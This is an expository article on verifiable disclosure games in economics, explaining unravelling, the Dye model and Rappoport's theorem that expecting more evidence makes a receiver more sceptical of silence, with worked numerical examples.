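# Verifiable disclosure games: how the evidence a receiver expects, and its cost, affect scepticism

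## Hard evidence, silence and the basic models

A verifiable disclosure game is an economic model of persuasion by evidence. A sender holds evidence that it can withhold but cannot fake. A receiver sees what the sender chooses to show and then acts, for example by offering a price, setting a wage, or convicting or acquitting a defendant. Economists have used these games since about 1980 to study sellers and buyers, companies and their shareholders, and prosecutors and juries. They are mostly interested in how the receiver interprets missing evidence, which may not exist or may have been withheld. In this literature, scepticism is the degree to which the receiver attributes missing evidence to concealment.

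Intuitively, a receiver should be more sceptical the more evidence they expect the sender to have. A buyer who thinks every seller has an inspection report will think badly of a seller who shows none. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves exactly when this intuition is right. Its theorem builds on two older and much simpler models. Silence fully reveals the sender's private information in the older of the two, but only partly in the Dye model.

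### Evidence and mere claims

A woman selling a used car has a mechanic's inspection report that ends in an overall score. She can show the report to the buyer or withhold it, but she cannot change the score, because the buyer could check it with the garage. She wants the highest possible offer, whatever the car's condition, while the buyer wants to offer what the car is worth. The report is verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence. Economists call the evidence a sender holds, including none at all, the sender's type.

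Now suppose she says only that it is the best car in town. Saying so costs her nothing, and the buyer cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Here it conveys no information, because if the claim raised the buyer's offer, every seller would make it, and the buyer could not use it to tell good cars from bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot verify that, if only because nobody has settled what "best" means. They can verify which medical school he attended, his class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him.

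What prevents forgery varies from case to case. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. Grossman adds that where checking is free, an honest seller would back every statement with a warranty, so buyers could treat a seller who refused one as having said nothing. Either way, lying is ruled out, and the seller decides only how much of the truth to tell.

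That decision depends on how the buyer interprets a missing report, which depends in turn on which sellers withhold their reports. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each side does its best given the other's plan. The seller shows whatever earns her the best offer, given how the buyer would respond to each thing she could show. The buyer makes the offer that suits him best given his beliefs about the car. He forms those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, wherever the rule applies.

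The formula applies to anything that sellers show, or fail to show, with positive probability under the plan. If no seller is supposed to show a score of 0.7 and one does anyway, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. The buyer's belief must still respect the hard facts, and a report with a score of 0.7 proves that the score is 0.7 whether he expected it or not. Milgrom adopts a strict definition of equilibrium that requires the buyer to act on any report he receives. Under a looser definition, the buyer could plan to ignore every report, and the salesman, seeing no point in reporting, would report nothing useful. Each would be doing his best given the other's plan, but a buyer who received a precise and relevant report would hardly ignore it.

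### Why silence unravels

Suppose the buyer knows that the seller has a report. Scores run from 0 to 1, every score is equally likely, and the score equals the car's value to the buyer. His best offer is the score he expects on average.

Suppose the buyer first treats a missing report as uninformative and offers 0.5, the average score over all cars. Every seller with a score above 0.5 would do better by showing her report, so the silent sellers have scores between 0 and 0.5. The buyer lowers his offer to their average, 0.25. A seller with a score of 0.3, who preferred to stay silent at the old offer, now shows her report too. The remaining silent scores lie between 0 and 0.25, so the offer falls to 0.125, and so on. After ten more halvings it is below 0.0002. Only a seller with a score of zero gains nothing by showing her report, so the buyer treats silence as a score of zero. Economists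 call this process unravelling, and both parties can work through it in their heads before they meet.

Grossman gives the example of a sealed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, since with three apples he could have said "at least three" and earned more. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If a seller narrows the possibilities to three named qualities, the buyer should assume the worst of the three. Grossman stresses that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, by asking which sellers would gain from saying so little.

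The argument can also start with the sender who has the best possible evidence, as in Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023). She will never accept an action that lumps her with anyone worse, because she can prove what she has. Once she discloses her evidence, the second best is in the same position, and then the third.

Milgrom's proof is shorter than either and does not go type by type. A seller can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium no seller gets less than full disclosure would bring. The buyer forms correct expectations, so his estimates, averaged over all cars, equal the average quality. Sellers therefore do no better on average than under full disclosure, and since none does worse, each gets what full disclosure would give her. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium as "extreme skepticism", because he draws from any report the least favourable conclusion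 it permits.

Grossman presents his 1981 result as a generalisation of Hart and Grossman (1980), *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, which studied disclosure by bidders for companies. He wanted to know what a law compelling sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. He concluded that compulsory disclosure would add nothing if evidence is free to show and check. Under that condition, even a monopolist selling a new product to customers who will never deal with him again would reveal its quality voluntarily.

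That is a strong conclusion, and it needs a good many assumptions:

- The sender cannot forge evidence.
- Every sender can prove exactly what she has. She does not need the option of vague statements; as Lipman points out, a choice between proving everything and proving nothing is enough.
- Showing evidence costs nothing, and the receiver has the time and ability to take it all in.
- The sender strictly gains from any improvement in the receiver's opinion of her, and the receiver knows this.
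- The receiver asks why a sender would stay silent and draws the right inference.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.

Some of these assumptions matter more than they seem to, including the one about the sender's gains. Suppose the car has a fixed price of 0.4 and the buyer can only take it or leave it. If no seller shows a report, the average car is worth 0.5, so the buyer buys. The owner of the best car could prove its quality, but she has no reason to because she would sell it at 0.4 anyway, so unravelling never begins. Lipman gives this as one equilibrium of the take-it-or-leave-it game. In another, every seller proves her score and the buyer accepts only the cars worth the price. Full disclosure is therefore still possible, but the unravelling argument no longer guarantees it.

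Limits on proof matter too. Lipman observes that a man with twenty dollars in his pocket can prove that he has at least ten by putting ten on the table, but can never prove that he has no more hidden. This is a serious problem for someone who wants the receiver to believe that she has nothing left to show, though not for a man who wants to look rich. This is where the last assumption on the list comes in. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme form of verifiability. He suggested making the amount of data the salesman has random and impossible to check, but did not develop the idea.

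### The Dye model

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are often reluctant to publish information they commonly have, such as their own forecasts of annual earnings. Publishing it would move the share price without revealing anything useful to rivals or changing what the firm will earn. If unravelling worked, managers would publish all of it. Dye's explanation, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed, is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any such information.

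In the Dye model the sender has evidence with some probability p, and can show all of it or nothing. If she has none, she cannot prove that she lacks it. Lipman illustrates this with piano playing. Someone who can play can prove it by playing, but playing badly doesn't prove that someone can't. A sender may also look for evidence and find none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, he says nothing, so that the buyer thinks it might have been inconclusive.

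In the car example, the seller has a report with probability p, regardless of the state of the car. If she has one, its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The silence action, a, is the offer the buyer makes when he sees no report.

Her decision comes first. A seller with a score of q gets q if she shows the report and a if she hides it. She therefore shows it when q is above a and hides it when q is below a. The threshold for disclosure is the silence action itself. (This equality is special to free disclosure; a cost of showing or hiding evidence would drive the two apart.)

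Now the buyer. A missing report has two possible explanations. With probability 1 − p the seller never had one, and her car is worth ½ on average. With probability p × a she has a report with a score below a, and those scores average a/2. The buyer's offer has to equal the average over both groups, each weighted by its probability:

a = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × a × (a/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × a]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

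p a² + 2(1 − p) a − (1 − p) = 0

Its only positive solution is a = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. Since p is the product of 1 − √(1 − p) and 1 + √(1 − p), a factor cancels, which leaves

a = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

By the same algebra, the buyer sees no report with probability √(1 − p). When the buyer sees no report, one is being hidden with probability 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the seller has a report (p) | Silence action and disclosure threshold (a) | Chance that the buyer sees no report | Chance that a missing report is a hidden one |
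|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Repeating the earlier chain of reasoning with p at 0.5 shows why unravelling stops short. The buyer first offers 0.5, and sellers with better scores disclose their reports. But half of all sellers have no report to disclose, whatever he offers, and their cars still average 0.5. They raise the average of the silent group, so his next offer is 0.417, where before it was 0.25. The offer after that is 0.414, and it stays there. Because the buyer can't tell sellers with bad reports from sellers with none, both get 0.41. That is less than the 0.5 that cars without reports are worth on average, but more than the average of about 0.21 for cars whose sellers hide bad reports.

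The silence action is unique, and not only in the uniform example. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives an argument for this that also shows how p affects it. Suppose the buyer guesses a threshold, perhaps wrongly, and works out the average quality of silent sellers if sellers used it. At a threshold of 0, nobody hides a report, so only sellers without one are silent and the average is 0.5. As the threshold rises, more sellers join the silent group, each with a score equal to the threshold. They lower the group's average while their score is below it and raise it once their score is above it. The average therefore falls until it equals the threshold, then rises back to 0.5 when everybody hides. Equilibrium requires the threshold and the average to be equal, which happens only at this minimum. So the silence action is the lowest offer that any guess about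 the threshold could justify. The buyer in the Dye model is as sceptical as he can consistently be, but the sellers who truly have no report limit his scepticism.

When p rises, silence is more likely to come from hiding at any given threshold. Hidden scores are worse than average, so the curve falls everywhere except at its two ends, and its lowest point falls too. The receiver's action after silence therefore falls when the sender is more likely to have evidence and the spread of possible evidence is fixed, a result Rappoport credits to Jung and Kwon. The threshold also falls, so sellers reveal more. As p approaches 1, the action after silence goes to zero and the Dye model turns into the unravelling model, but slowly. Even when 99 sellers in 100 have a report, a silent seller still gets 0.09, and sellers with the worst scores still hide them.

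When p rises, every seller who shows nothing gets a lower offer, including those who have nothing to show. A seller who shows a good report still gets its score. If reports really do become more common and the buyer has the right p, sellers do not lose on average. His offers still average 0.5, the average quality across all sellers, because the losses are matched by the gains of sellers with good cars who now have a report to show and would not have had one before. Sellers lose on average when the buyer's expectation rises without any increase in the evidence sellers have. If one seller in ten has a report, sellers get 0.50 on average when the buyer knows this, but 0.27 when he believes that nine in ten have one. Rappoport separates these two comparisons, and his theorem concerns what the receiver believes, with the sender's actual evidence held fixed.

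In the Dye model, expecting more evidence always means trusting silence less. The question is easy there because the sender has everything or nothing, so "more evidence" can only mean a higher chance of everything. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) object that companies receive many pieces of news over many periods, and a manager who decides whether to release one piece has to think about the next. Rappoport's prosecutor might have DNA evidence, a witness, some other forensic evidence, or any combination. If a juror becomes surer that there is DNA and less sure that there is a witness, it isn't clear whether she expects more evidence or less, let alone whether she should think worse of a prosecutor who brings only the witness. A sender with several pieces can also show some and hide others, so the receiver has to consider which pieces are missing as well as whether any are. Evidence is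 also rarely free. A seller who would have to pay to show a report has an innocent reason not to show it, a seller who risks a fine for hiding one has a reason to disclose it, and a seller who must pay for the inspection may prefer not to have the car inspected at all. The Dye model therefore leaves open whether expecting more evidence still means trusting silence less when evidence comes in parts or somebody has to pay for it.

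## What it means to expect more evidence

Rappoport's model allows for evidence that comes in parts. He introduces the model in a 2018 draft of his paper with the story of an entrepreneur who tests new software on outside users and then reports to an investor, who decides how much money to give her. The test can end in four ways. It may produce nothing usable, perhaps because of a bug. The users may like the software more than she expected. They may find it too hard for anyone but scientists. Or her engineers may discover that it is too hard and partly fix the problem by writing a tutorial.

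These four outcomes are the entrepreneur's possible types. User reviews can prove that the software did well, or that it is hard to use. She can also show the tutorial, but the investor would then realise that the software was hard to use without it. She can always claim that the test produced nothing usable, but she can never prove it.

| Outcome of the test | What she can pass it off as | Worth to the investor | Investor's first belief | Investor's second belief | Second divided by first |
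|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | – | 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Hard to use | Nothing usable | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Hard to use, with a tutorial | Hard to use, or nothing usable | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Better than expected | Nothing usable | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |

The investor starts with the first belief, in which all four outcomes are equally likely. He moves to the second when he learns that the test and the engineers are better than he thought.

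### The model

Rappoport ranks types by a disclosure order, in which type A ranks above type B if A can pass for B by withholding evidence. Every type can show all its evidence. If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C by withholding both sets of extra evidence. At most one of two different types can pass for the other. Some pairs are unranked because neither type can pass for the other, such as an entrepreneur with only good reviews and one with only a tutorial. In the Dye model, every type with evidence ranks above the type with none, and no other pair is ranked.

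The sender wants the highest possible action, whatever her type. The receiver can have almost any preferences, as long as for each type he likes one action best and his payoff falls smoothly, at an increasing rate, as the action moves away from that one in either direction. (Formally, his payoff is strictly concave and continuously differentiable in the action, and has a maximum.) He then has exactly one best action for any belief about the sender. For example, an investor whose loss is the square of the difference between what he pays and what the software is worth will pay what he expects it to be worth.

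In the model, how much evidence a type holds need not be related to how good that type is. The entrepreneur with a tutorial and the one with good reviews both have more to show than the one with nothing usable, whose software is worth 3. The software with the tutorial is worth 1, and the software with good reviews is worth 5. Another investor might rank all four types differently, but the disclosure order would stay the same.

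### The more-evidence order

Let f and g be two beliefs that a receiver might hold about the sender's type, and write f(t) for the probability of type t under f. By Rappoport's definition, f expects more evidence than g if

f(t) g(t′) ≥ f(t′) g(t) whenever t can pass for t′.

If none of these probabilities is zero, dividing gives a version that is easier to read:

f(t) / f(t′) ≥ g(t) / g(t′) whenever t can pass for t′.

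Belief f expects more evidence than g if the ratio of a type's probability under f to its probability under g is always at least as high as the ratio for any type it can pass for. The last column of the table gives these ratios. They rise from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1 as the entrepreneur adds bad reviews and then a tutorial, and from 1/3 to 2 when she adds good reviews. The investor's second belief therefore expects more evidence than his first.

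Statisticians call this pattern monotone likelihood ratio dominance when every pair of types is ranked. Rappoport applies it only to pairs that the disclosure order ranks, so the relative odds of unranked types, which hold different kinds of evidence, can rise or fall.

That freedom matters for the juror who becomes surer of DNA and less sure of a witness. Suppose she thinks each is 50% likely, but that police who have one seldom look for the other. She puts the chance that the prosecutor has nothing at 10%, DNA alone at 40%, a witness alone at 40% and both at 10%. She then hears that the laboratory now tests more of its samples, and becomes 80% sure there is DNA. If she learns nothing else, her four probabilities become 4%, 64%, 16% and 16%. The chance of a witness has fallen from 50% to 32%, but she still expects more evidence under the definition, because each type with DNA is 1.6 times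 as likely as before, each type without it is 0.4 times as likely, and a prosecutor can hide DNA but can't add it.

Now suppose she considers DNA and a witness independent of each other, and she raises her estimate of the chance of DNA but lowers her estimate of the chance of a witness. The odds of DNA alone against nothing rise, and the odds of a witness alone against nothing fall, so her old and new beliefs can't be ranked by how much evidence she expects. When the pieces are independent, she expects more evidence only if the chance she assigns to each one rises or stays the same.

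The definition also covers earlier results about the Dye model, where it requires only that no piece of evidence become less likely relative to having none. Raising the probability p of having evidence meets this requirement, as does adding new kinds of evidence that the sender might hold, a change that Guttman and colleagues studied.

### What Rappoport proves

Theorem 1 has two directions. In the first, f expects more evidence than g. Then every type that is possible under both beliefs gets an action under f that is no higher than its action under g, and this holds whatever the receiver's preferences. (These games can have several equilibria. The theorem concerns the receiver-optimal one, whose outcome *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) also derives from a requirement on what groups of sender types could gain together.)

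In the software example, the entrepreneur shows good reviews if she has them and otherwise claims that the test produced nothing usable. After that claim, the investor pays 4/3 under his first belief, the average of 3, 0 and 1, and pays 1 under his second. (Rappoport's draft gives 6/5, but the probabilities it lists yield 1.) An entrepreneur with good reviews gets 5 under either belief. Types like this, who prove exactly what they have, lose nothing when the receiver becomes more sceptical, which is partly why the inequality in the theorem is weak.

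The investor has also become more optimistic about the software. Before the entrepreneur reports anything, he expects it to be worth 3 under his second belief, up from 2.25 under his first. Yet he is less generous to her if she stays silent. Rappoport's definition doesn't involve optimism, since evidence can be good or bad news depending on who receives it.

The theorem covers all receivers because Rappoport wants to separate scepticism from everything else that might change the receiver's action. A receiver who comes to believe that good types are more common will often act more generously, but it would be odd to say that he has become less suspicious of missing evidence. If a change in belief lowers the action for every type, whatever the receiver's preferences, the effect can't depend on which types he values.

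The converse also holds. Suppose f and g give positive probability to the same types and, whatever the receiver's preferences, every type gets an action under f no higher than under g. Then f must expect more evidence than g. To prove this, Rappoport takes a pair of types that breaks the inequality and constructs a receiver who treats the lower-ranked one better under f. So when the juror who considers DNA and a witness independent raises one estimate and lowers the other, her new belief could make her more or less generous to some type of prosecutor, depending on her preferences.

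The converse needs the condition on possible types because the definition also compares types that one of the beliefs rules out, and these types may not affect the actions the theorem compares. Suppose two buyers both consider only one type of seller possible, and she can't pass for any other type, nor can any other type pass for her. Both buyers offer her what her car is worth, so we can't tell from their offers to her which buyer expects more evidence from the other types.

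### Why a larger expected amount is not enough

A simpler definition is that a receiver expects more evidence when he thinks the sender probably has more pieces of it. The usual way to make this precise is first-order stochastic dominance. One belief dominates another if, for every number n, it gives at least as high a chance that the sender has n or more pieces.

Suppose a sender has 0, 1 or 2 pieces of evidence. A sender with none is worth 10 to the receiver, a sender with one is worth 0 and a sender with two is worth 20. The sender can hide any pieces she has. The receiver's action equals the worth he expects her to have. A sender with two pieces shows both and gets 20. A sender with one piece hides it, because showing it would get her 0. Senders with no evidence and senders with one piece therefore both stay silent.

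| Chance of 0, 1 and 2 pieces | Chance of at least one piece | Chance of two pieces | Silence action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4 |

A receiver who moves from the first row to the second expects the sender to have more evidence by any ordinary measure. Both probabilities in the middle columns are higher, and the average number of pieces rises from 1 to 1.2. Yet he treats silence more favourably, because the silent group now contains three senders with nothing for every two who are hiding something, whereas the numbers were equal before. Definition 1 excludes this change because a sender with one piece can pass for a sender with none, and senders with one piece have become less likely relative to senders with none. The third row satisfies the definition, and the silence action falls in that row.

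Moving from the first row to the second would have the opposite effect on a receiver who dislikes evidence. If the three types are worth 20, 10 and 0 to him, every sender stays silent, and his action falls from 10 to 8. The same change in belief makes one receiver more generous and another less generous, so it can't count as a change in scepticism alone.

Dominance fails because it compares the beliefs as a whole, while the silence action depends only on the odds within the silent group. The types in that group depend on the receiver's preferences, so a comparison that holds for every receiver has to hold within any group that might form. Rappoport's 2018 draft credits Milgrom with showing that one belief dominates another within every subset of a ranked list only if the likelihood ratios rise along the list, as Definition 1 requires.

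The same distinction applies when pieces of evidence vary in content as well as number. An entrepreneur might hold any number of customer reviews, each with zero to five stars, and show whichever she likes. Suppose an investor's belief about the number of reviews shifts so that any larger number becomes more likely relative to any smaller number, while his view of what a typical review contains stays the same. Rappoport shows that the investor then expects more evidence. If the shift satisfies only stochastic dominance, some investor would pay more than before to an entrepreneur with some particular set of reviews.

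Demanding agreement among all conceivable receivers may seem excessive, since almost any investor would rather fund an entrepreneur with happy customers than one with angry ones. Rappoport's 2018 draft has a second theorem, for receivers who agree on part of the ranking of values. If they all consider t at least as good as t′, t has no reason to pass for t′, and the odds between the two can usually be ignored. The only imitations that matter are those that might benefit some sender facing one of these receivers. In the three-row example, suppose that all receivers consider two pieces the best thing a sender can have. The only imitation left is hiding a single piece, so only the odds of one piece against none matter. These odds fall from the first row to the second, so in the relevant sense the receiver expects *less* evidence in the second row and, as the second theorem predicts, the silence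 action rises.

### Which beliefs a sender wants to face

Theorem 1 also implies that a sender would like the receiver to expect less evidence. Suppose f and g both treat every type as possible. Rappoport's corollary is that f expects more evidence than g if and only if every sender does at least as well on average against a receiver with belief g as against one with belief f, whatever the receiver's preferences and whatever evidence the sender is actually likely to have. If no type does worse under g, then no average over types can be worse either. Conversely, if some type did better under f, a sender who was nearly certain to be that type would prefer f.

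The corollary implies that a prosecutor choosing between two jurors should prefer the one who expects less evidence, even before he knows what his investigators will find or how either juror weighs witness testimony against fingerprints. An entrepreneur who will need money again next year has a reason not to raise her investor's expectations of what she will be able to prove by then. When two receivers can't be ranked by how much evidence they expect, the sender's best choice depends on preferences and evidence that the sender may not know.

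If the sender's actual evidence changes along with the receiver's belief, she may gain on average, whereas sellers in the car example only broke even. If the four outcomes of the software test are equally likely and the investor knows it, the entrepreneur gets 2.25 on average. If he switches to his second belief while the true odds stay the same, she gets 1 three times in four and 5 the rest of the time, an average of 2. But if the test and the engineers have improved as much as he thinks, she gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, and her average rises to 3. She still gets 1 instead of 4/3 when she is silent, but she is silent less often because good reviews have become twice as common.

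Lichtig and Weksler (2022), in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, object that when a receiver expects more evidence in Rappoport's sense, his view of the world typically changes too, as the investor's higher estimate of the software shows. The receiver's payoffs under the two beliefs are then hard to compare, because he may gain or lose simply from facing better or worse products. In their model, the odds of each state of the world are fixed, and the sender's evidence consists of signals about the state. If the signals become more informative, meaning that one could recreate the old signals by adding noise to the new ones, the receiver gains or at least doesn't lose in his favourite equilibrium.

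The car example from the Dye model shows the difference. Suppose half of all sellers have a mechanic's report, but the report reveals nothing about the car. Every seller, silent or not, then gets 0.50. If the report instead reveals the exact score, with the same cars and the same share of sellers holding reports, a silent seller gets 0.41. The buyer gains, because his average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.057, even though sellers with poor scores still hide them. Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly, because it keeps the value of each type fixed and changes only how likely the types are, whereas a better report changes those values.

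### Senders who may be honest

So far, every sender has hidden evidence whenever doing so helps them. Suppose instead that some senders are honest and always show everything they have. An honest sender and a strategic one may hold the same evidence, but they count as different types because only the strategic one can pass for other senders, honest or strategic, who have the same evidence or less.

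If the chance that the sender is honest falls, a strategic type becomes more likely relative to any honest type it could imitate. If the receiver's view of what strategic senders hold stays the same, the odds between any two strategic types don't change. The change therefore satisfies Definition 1, so the receiver expects more evidence. By Theorem 1, he then treats every type no more generously than before.

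In the car example, suppose that nine sellers in ten have a report. A silent seller gets 0.24 if all sellers are strategic, 0.30 if half are honest, and 0.42 if nine in ten are honest. Honest sellers show their poor scores, so a larger share of the silent sellers have no report. This raises what every silent seller gets, including strategic sellers who are hiding poor scores. An honest seller without a report gets less when more of the other sellers are strategic.

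"More evidence" is a slightly misleading name for this case, because nine sellers in ten have a report throughout and only the number who would hide it changes. Rappoport's order depends on how likely the receiver thinks it is that the sender could imitate a different type, and having more evidence is one thing that can make this possible.

People may also disclose everything because they want the receiver to make the right decision. Rappoport's 2018 draft gives the example of a good police officer, who wants to find out the truth rather than convict the defendant. Kim and Pogach (2014) found that with cheap talk, senders who share the receiver's goals lead to different outcomes from senders who are unable to hide anything, and that the receiver may prefer either kind, depending on the details. Rappoport shows that with verifiable evidence, each type gets the same action in both cases in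 the receiver-optimal equilibrium, and that a fall in the chance of either kind of sender makes the receiver more sceptical.

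## Why expecting more evidence lowers trust

In the Dye model, senders who hide evidence are worth no more than those who have none. A receiver who expects more evidence thinks a larger share of silent senders are hiding it, and so takes a lower action after silence.

Rappoport finds this explanation compelling but incomplete, because it assumes that senders who hide evidence are worth less than the senders they imitate. That need not be true when evidence comes in parts.

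### Two witnesses

Rappoport's example is a trial for a crime committed between 8 and 11 in the morning. Witness A was at the scene around 8 and witness B around 11. Each may say that they did or didn't see the defendant commit the crime, and investigators can look for B only if A has made a usable statement. The prosecutor may therefore have no statement, one from A alone, or one from each witness, which makes seven types in all. The juror thinks the seven are equally likely, and her action is the strength she expects the prosecutor's case to have.

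A case with no usable statement has a strength of 0.5. If A saw the crime and B has made no usable statement, the strength is 0.6. If both saw it, the strength is 0, because one statement puts the crime at 8 and the other at 11, and the court would throw the case out. In equilibrium, the prosecutors with these three cases get the same action, 0.37, which is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 0. Types that get the same action in equilibrium form a pooled set, or pool.

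This happens most simply when all three prosecutors present no witness. A prosecutor with one favourable witness, A, then gets no more than a prosecutor with nothing, because a prosecutor with both witnesses could also present A alone. If the prosecutor with only A and the prosecutor with both witnesses each presented A alone, the juror would put the strength of their cases at 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0, and they would do better to stay silent.

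If the juror expects more evidence, A's sighting becomes more likely relative to no statement, which pushes the average up because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But two sightings also become more likely relative to A's alone, which pushes the average down. We can't tell from the simple explanation which effect is larger, but Theorem 1 implies that the average doesn't rise.

If A's sighting alone became twice as likely relative to no statement, while the odds of two sightings against no statement stayed the same, the average would rise to 0.43. But the juror would not be expecting more evidence in Rappoport's sense, because two sightings would have become less likely relative to A's alone. To meet that definition, two sightings must also become at least twice as likely relative to no statement, and the average is then 0.34 or lower.

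### Downward-biased groups

To turn this into a general argument, Rappoport had to find out what pools have in common. Take any group of types, and call a part of it closed if nobody in that part can pass for anyone in the rest of the group. The group is *downward biased* if every closed part is worth at least as much, on average, as the whole group. (For a receiver whose action isn't an average, "worth" means the action he would choose if he knew only that the sender belonged to the group. One sentence in Rappoport's paper has "lower" where his formula and numbers require "higher".)

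The witness pool has two closed parts besides the pool itself. The first contains only the prosecutor with no statement, whose case has a strength of 0.5. The second also includes the prosecutor with A's sighting alone, and its average strength is 0.55. Both figures are above 0.37, so the pool is downward biased, even though strength first rises and then falls as the prosecutor gains witnesses.

Pools in the receiver-optimal equilibrium are downward-biased because the receiver would split any pool that wasn't. If a closed part of a pool were worth less than the whole, he could treat its members worse than the others, and they couldn't avoid this by passing for the others. In a downward-biased pool, any closed part that differs in value from the rest is worth more. If the receiver treated its members better, some of the others would hide evidence to join them, and the pool would form again.

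Rappoport's Proposition 1 gives a test for whether a division of all the types into groups, ranked by value, describes the receiver-optimal equilibrium. The equilibrium division is the only one in which every group is downward biased and no type can pass for a type in a higher group.

The proof shows that the receiver can't gain from any other arrangement. A sender who can pass for another type can always get what that type gets, so the receiver can never give less to a type than to one it can imitate. Within the witness pool, the juror could therefore only treat the prosecutor with no statement worse (say, an action of 0.3) and the others better (0.4). But the prosecutor with no statement deserves 0.5 and the other two deserve 0.3 on average, so both changes move her actions further from these values. If the juror's loss is the square of her error, her total loss over the three types rises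 from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Building the equilibrium from the lowest pool

Rappoport also gives a procedure for finding the pools. It starts with all the types and finds the closed group that is worth least, merging any groups that tie. This group is the lowest pool. The procedure then removes that pool, finds the closed group worth least among the remaining types, and continues until no types are left.

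In the witness example, every closed group includes the prosecutor with no statement, because all the others can pass for him. The strongest cases are those in which just one of the two witnesses saw the crime, and adding either case to a group would raise the group's average. That leaves four groups that could be the lowest pool.

| Types in the group | Average strength |
|---|---|
| No statement | 0.50 |
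| No statement; A saw nothing; neither A nor B saw anything | 0.43 |
| No statement; A saw the crime; both A and B saw it | 0.37 |
| All five of these types | 0.38 |

The third and lowest group is the pool described above. Of the four remaining types, the prosecutor whose only witness saw nothing pools at 0.40 with the one whose two witnesses both saw nothing. They present A, an unhelpful witness, because silence would get them only 0.37. The two prosecutors with one sighting and one denial present both witnesses.

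Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) had already found the rule for the lowest pool in the Dye model and called it the minimum principle. It explains why the silence action in the car example was the lowest offer that any guess about the threshold could justify. Rappoport's procedure extends the principle to any disclosure order and reapplies it to each remaining set of types. The procedure also works from the top down, removing at each step the most valuable group that no type outside it can imitate.

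If we want the action for only one type, we can use a formula instead. Theorem 2 of the paper amounts to this:

action for type t = min over L, max over U, of V(L ∩ U)

Here L can be any closed group that contains t, and U can be any group that contains t and no outsider can imitate. V(L ∩ U) is the receiver's best action towards the types in both groups.

The entrepreneur from the software example has found that her product is hard to use. The four outcomes are again equally likely, with values of 3 for nothing usable, 0 for hard to use, 1 with a tutorial and 5 for good reviews.

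| Types in L | V for the different choices of U | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable; hard to use | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nothing usable; hard to use; tutorial | 0.5, 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Nothing usable; hard to use; good reviews | 0, 2.5, 2.67 | 2.67 |
| All four | 0.5, 2, 2.25 | 2.25 |

The lowest value in the last column is 1.33, or 4/3, which is the silence action found earlier. The maximum in the formula reflects her choice of whom to imitate. She gains by claiming that the test produced nothing usable, because software without test results is worth more than hers. The minimum reflects how other senders respond. An entrepreneur with a tutorial also stays silent, which lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.33, but an entrepreneur with good reviews does not, because she can prove that her software is worth 5. A sender deciding whether to imitate another type therefore has to consider both what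 that type is worth and who else could imitate it.

### Why a pool loses value

By Proposition 4, a group of types is downward biased under a given receiver belief if and only if its value under that belief is no higher than its value under every belief in which the receiver expects less evidence. Downward bias is also the property that holds a pool together, so a pool's value falls when the receiver expects more evidence.

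The reason is easiest to see when the receiver's action is an average. Suppose the odds of the three types in the witness pool change from 1:1:1 to 1:2:3, ordered from least evidence to most. If the old pool has one prosecutor of each type, two additions produce the new one. The first adds a prosecutor with A's sighting alone and one with both sightings, whose cases have an average strength of 0.3. The second adds another prosecutor with both sightings, whose case has a strength of 0. Each addition has a lower average than the pool it joins, so the pool's average falls from 0.37 to 0.34 and then to 0.28.

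The same reasoning works for any downward-biased group. Suppose we list the group's types by the ratio of their new probability to their old one, from lowest to highest. If the receiver now expects more evidence, we can arrange the list so that no type comes before one it can pass for. Wherever we cut the list, the types before the cut form a closed part, so they are worth at least the group's average, and the types after it are worth at most that average. The change in belief adds weight to the types after each cut, and each addition is worth no more than the original average, so the new average can't be higher.

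Rappoport's own proof merges types step by step, and the 2018 draft illustrates it with the software test. Suppose the investor comes to think that an unusable test is less likely and a tutorial more likely, so the odds of nothing usable, hard to use, tutorial and good reviews change from equal to 2:3:4:3. The entrepreneur still shows only good reviews and otherwise stays silent. After silence, the investor now pays (2 × 3 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 9, or 10/9, down from 4/3.

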